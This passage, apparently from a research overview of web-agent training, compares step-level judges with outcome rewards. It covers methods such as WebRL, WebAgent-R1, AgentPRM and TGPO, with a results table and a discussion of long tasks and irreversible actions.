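*WebRL* and *WebAgent-R1*, both from 2025, applied reinforcement learning to whole attempts in this way. Each raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's score on WebArena-Lite from below 10% to above 40%. GPT-4o scores about the same when a trained judge checks five proposals at every step, while the trained Llama agents need only one. The comparison is loose because the Llama agents practised on the test's own websites and the judges had mostly learned from other sites. OpAgent's 71.6% on the full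 WebArena is weaker evidence for any kind of reward, since that system ran mostly on Gemini 3 Pro.

Outcome training needs the most interaction with websites, so methods like *WebRL* and *WebAgent-R1* usually train in simulated environments, as Chen and colleagues point out. It also needs a reliable check for every task. People wrote those checks for WebArena. *WebRL* trained a model to judge finished attempts, so the reward again depends on a model's judgement, but only once per attempt.

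The table lists one main result for each source of information. The gains come from different agents and tests, so they can't be used to rank the four approaches.

| Approach | Source of truth | Human labels | Live interaction needed | Measured gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on demonstrations (WebArbiter) | Actions that people took | 851 recorded tasks | Only to record the demonstrations | GPT-4o-mini from 23.5% to 40.5% on WebArena-Lite | Less accurate on unfamiliar sites |
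| Judge shown predicted pages | Pages that real actions led to | None to train the predictor | Recordings of different actions from the same page | GPT-4o from 21.8% to 28.5% on WebArena-Lite | A language model still makes the choice |
| Values from outcomes (AgentPRM) | Final result of each attempt | 300 demonstrations and a success check | 16 attempts per training task | 3B agent from 46.0% to 76.0% on WebShop, with search | Needs a site where failed attempts do no harm |
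| Outcome reward alone (*WebRL*, *WebAgent-R1*) | Final result of each attempt | Success checks or labelled attempts | New attempts throughout training | 8B agents from below 10% to above 40% on WebArena-Lite | Learns nothing when every attempt fails |

### Whether step judgements are necessary

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that step reward models and tree search had both failed while it was developing R1, a model trained to reason through problems in text. Lin and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, also reported failures with step rewards. The success of these two models made outcome reward the obvious thing to try for web agents.

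A program that checks the final booking is much harder to fool than a step judge. If attempts are cheap, the money may also be better spent on more attempts than on judging every step.

The evidence for training web agents on trained judges' scores is also thin. *Web-Shepherd* and Zhang and colleagues show only that a judge can choose better actions for an agent whose weights don't change, and both leave training on the judge's scores to future work. Xi and colleagues used AgentPRM's scores in reinforcement learning, and training was more stable than with their other reward models, but the tasks were a grid world and a crafting game. Of the methods compared here, only TGPO trained a web agent on its step rewards, and it used stored attempts.

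Lin and colleagues argue that agent tasks need step rewards more than text reasoning does. An agent can waste steps by going back and forth or repeating an action, and if it still succeeds, the outcome reward credits the wasted steps too. In a household simulation, their starting agent cooled a lettuce and put it on the counter as instructed, then opened and closed the fridge until it ran out of steps. The QLASS value model gave closing the fridge a value of only 0.10. On live websites, TGPO reduced redundant steps per task from 3.3 to 2.5. A small penalty for every step might achieve some of this without a judge, but it would also discourage useful checks.

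Long tasks are a more serious problem for outcome reward. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and any mistake ruins the task. It succeeds on 23% of 14-step tasks but only 1.5% of 40-step tasks. If it makes eight attempts at each task, all eight fail on 12% of the shorter tasks and 89% of the longer ones. Methods that compare attempts at the same task get no training signal when every attempt fails. Step rewards could still distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Starting with easier tasks or giving credit for verified subgoals could also help, and neither requires a model to judge each step.

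The strongest reason to judge individual steps is that some actions can't be undone. *Web-Shepherd* gives the example of buying a non-refundable plane ticket. Choosing the best of eight attempts doesn't help there, because the agent may already have bought the wrong ticket. Training on copies of websites avoids this problem, but a deployed agent can still make real payments. The user, a fixed rule or a judge that checks only risky actions could decide whether to approve them, so even this case doesn't require a reward for all 14 steps.
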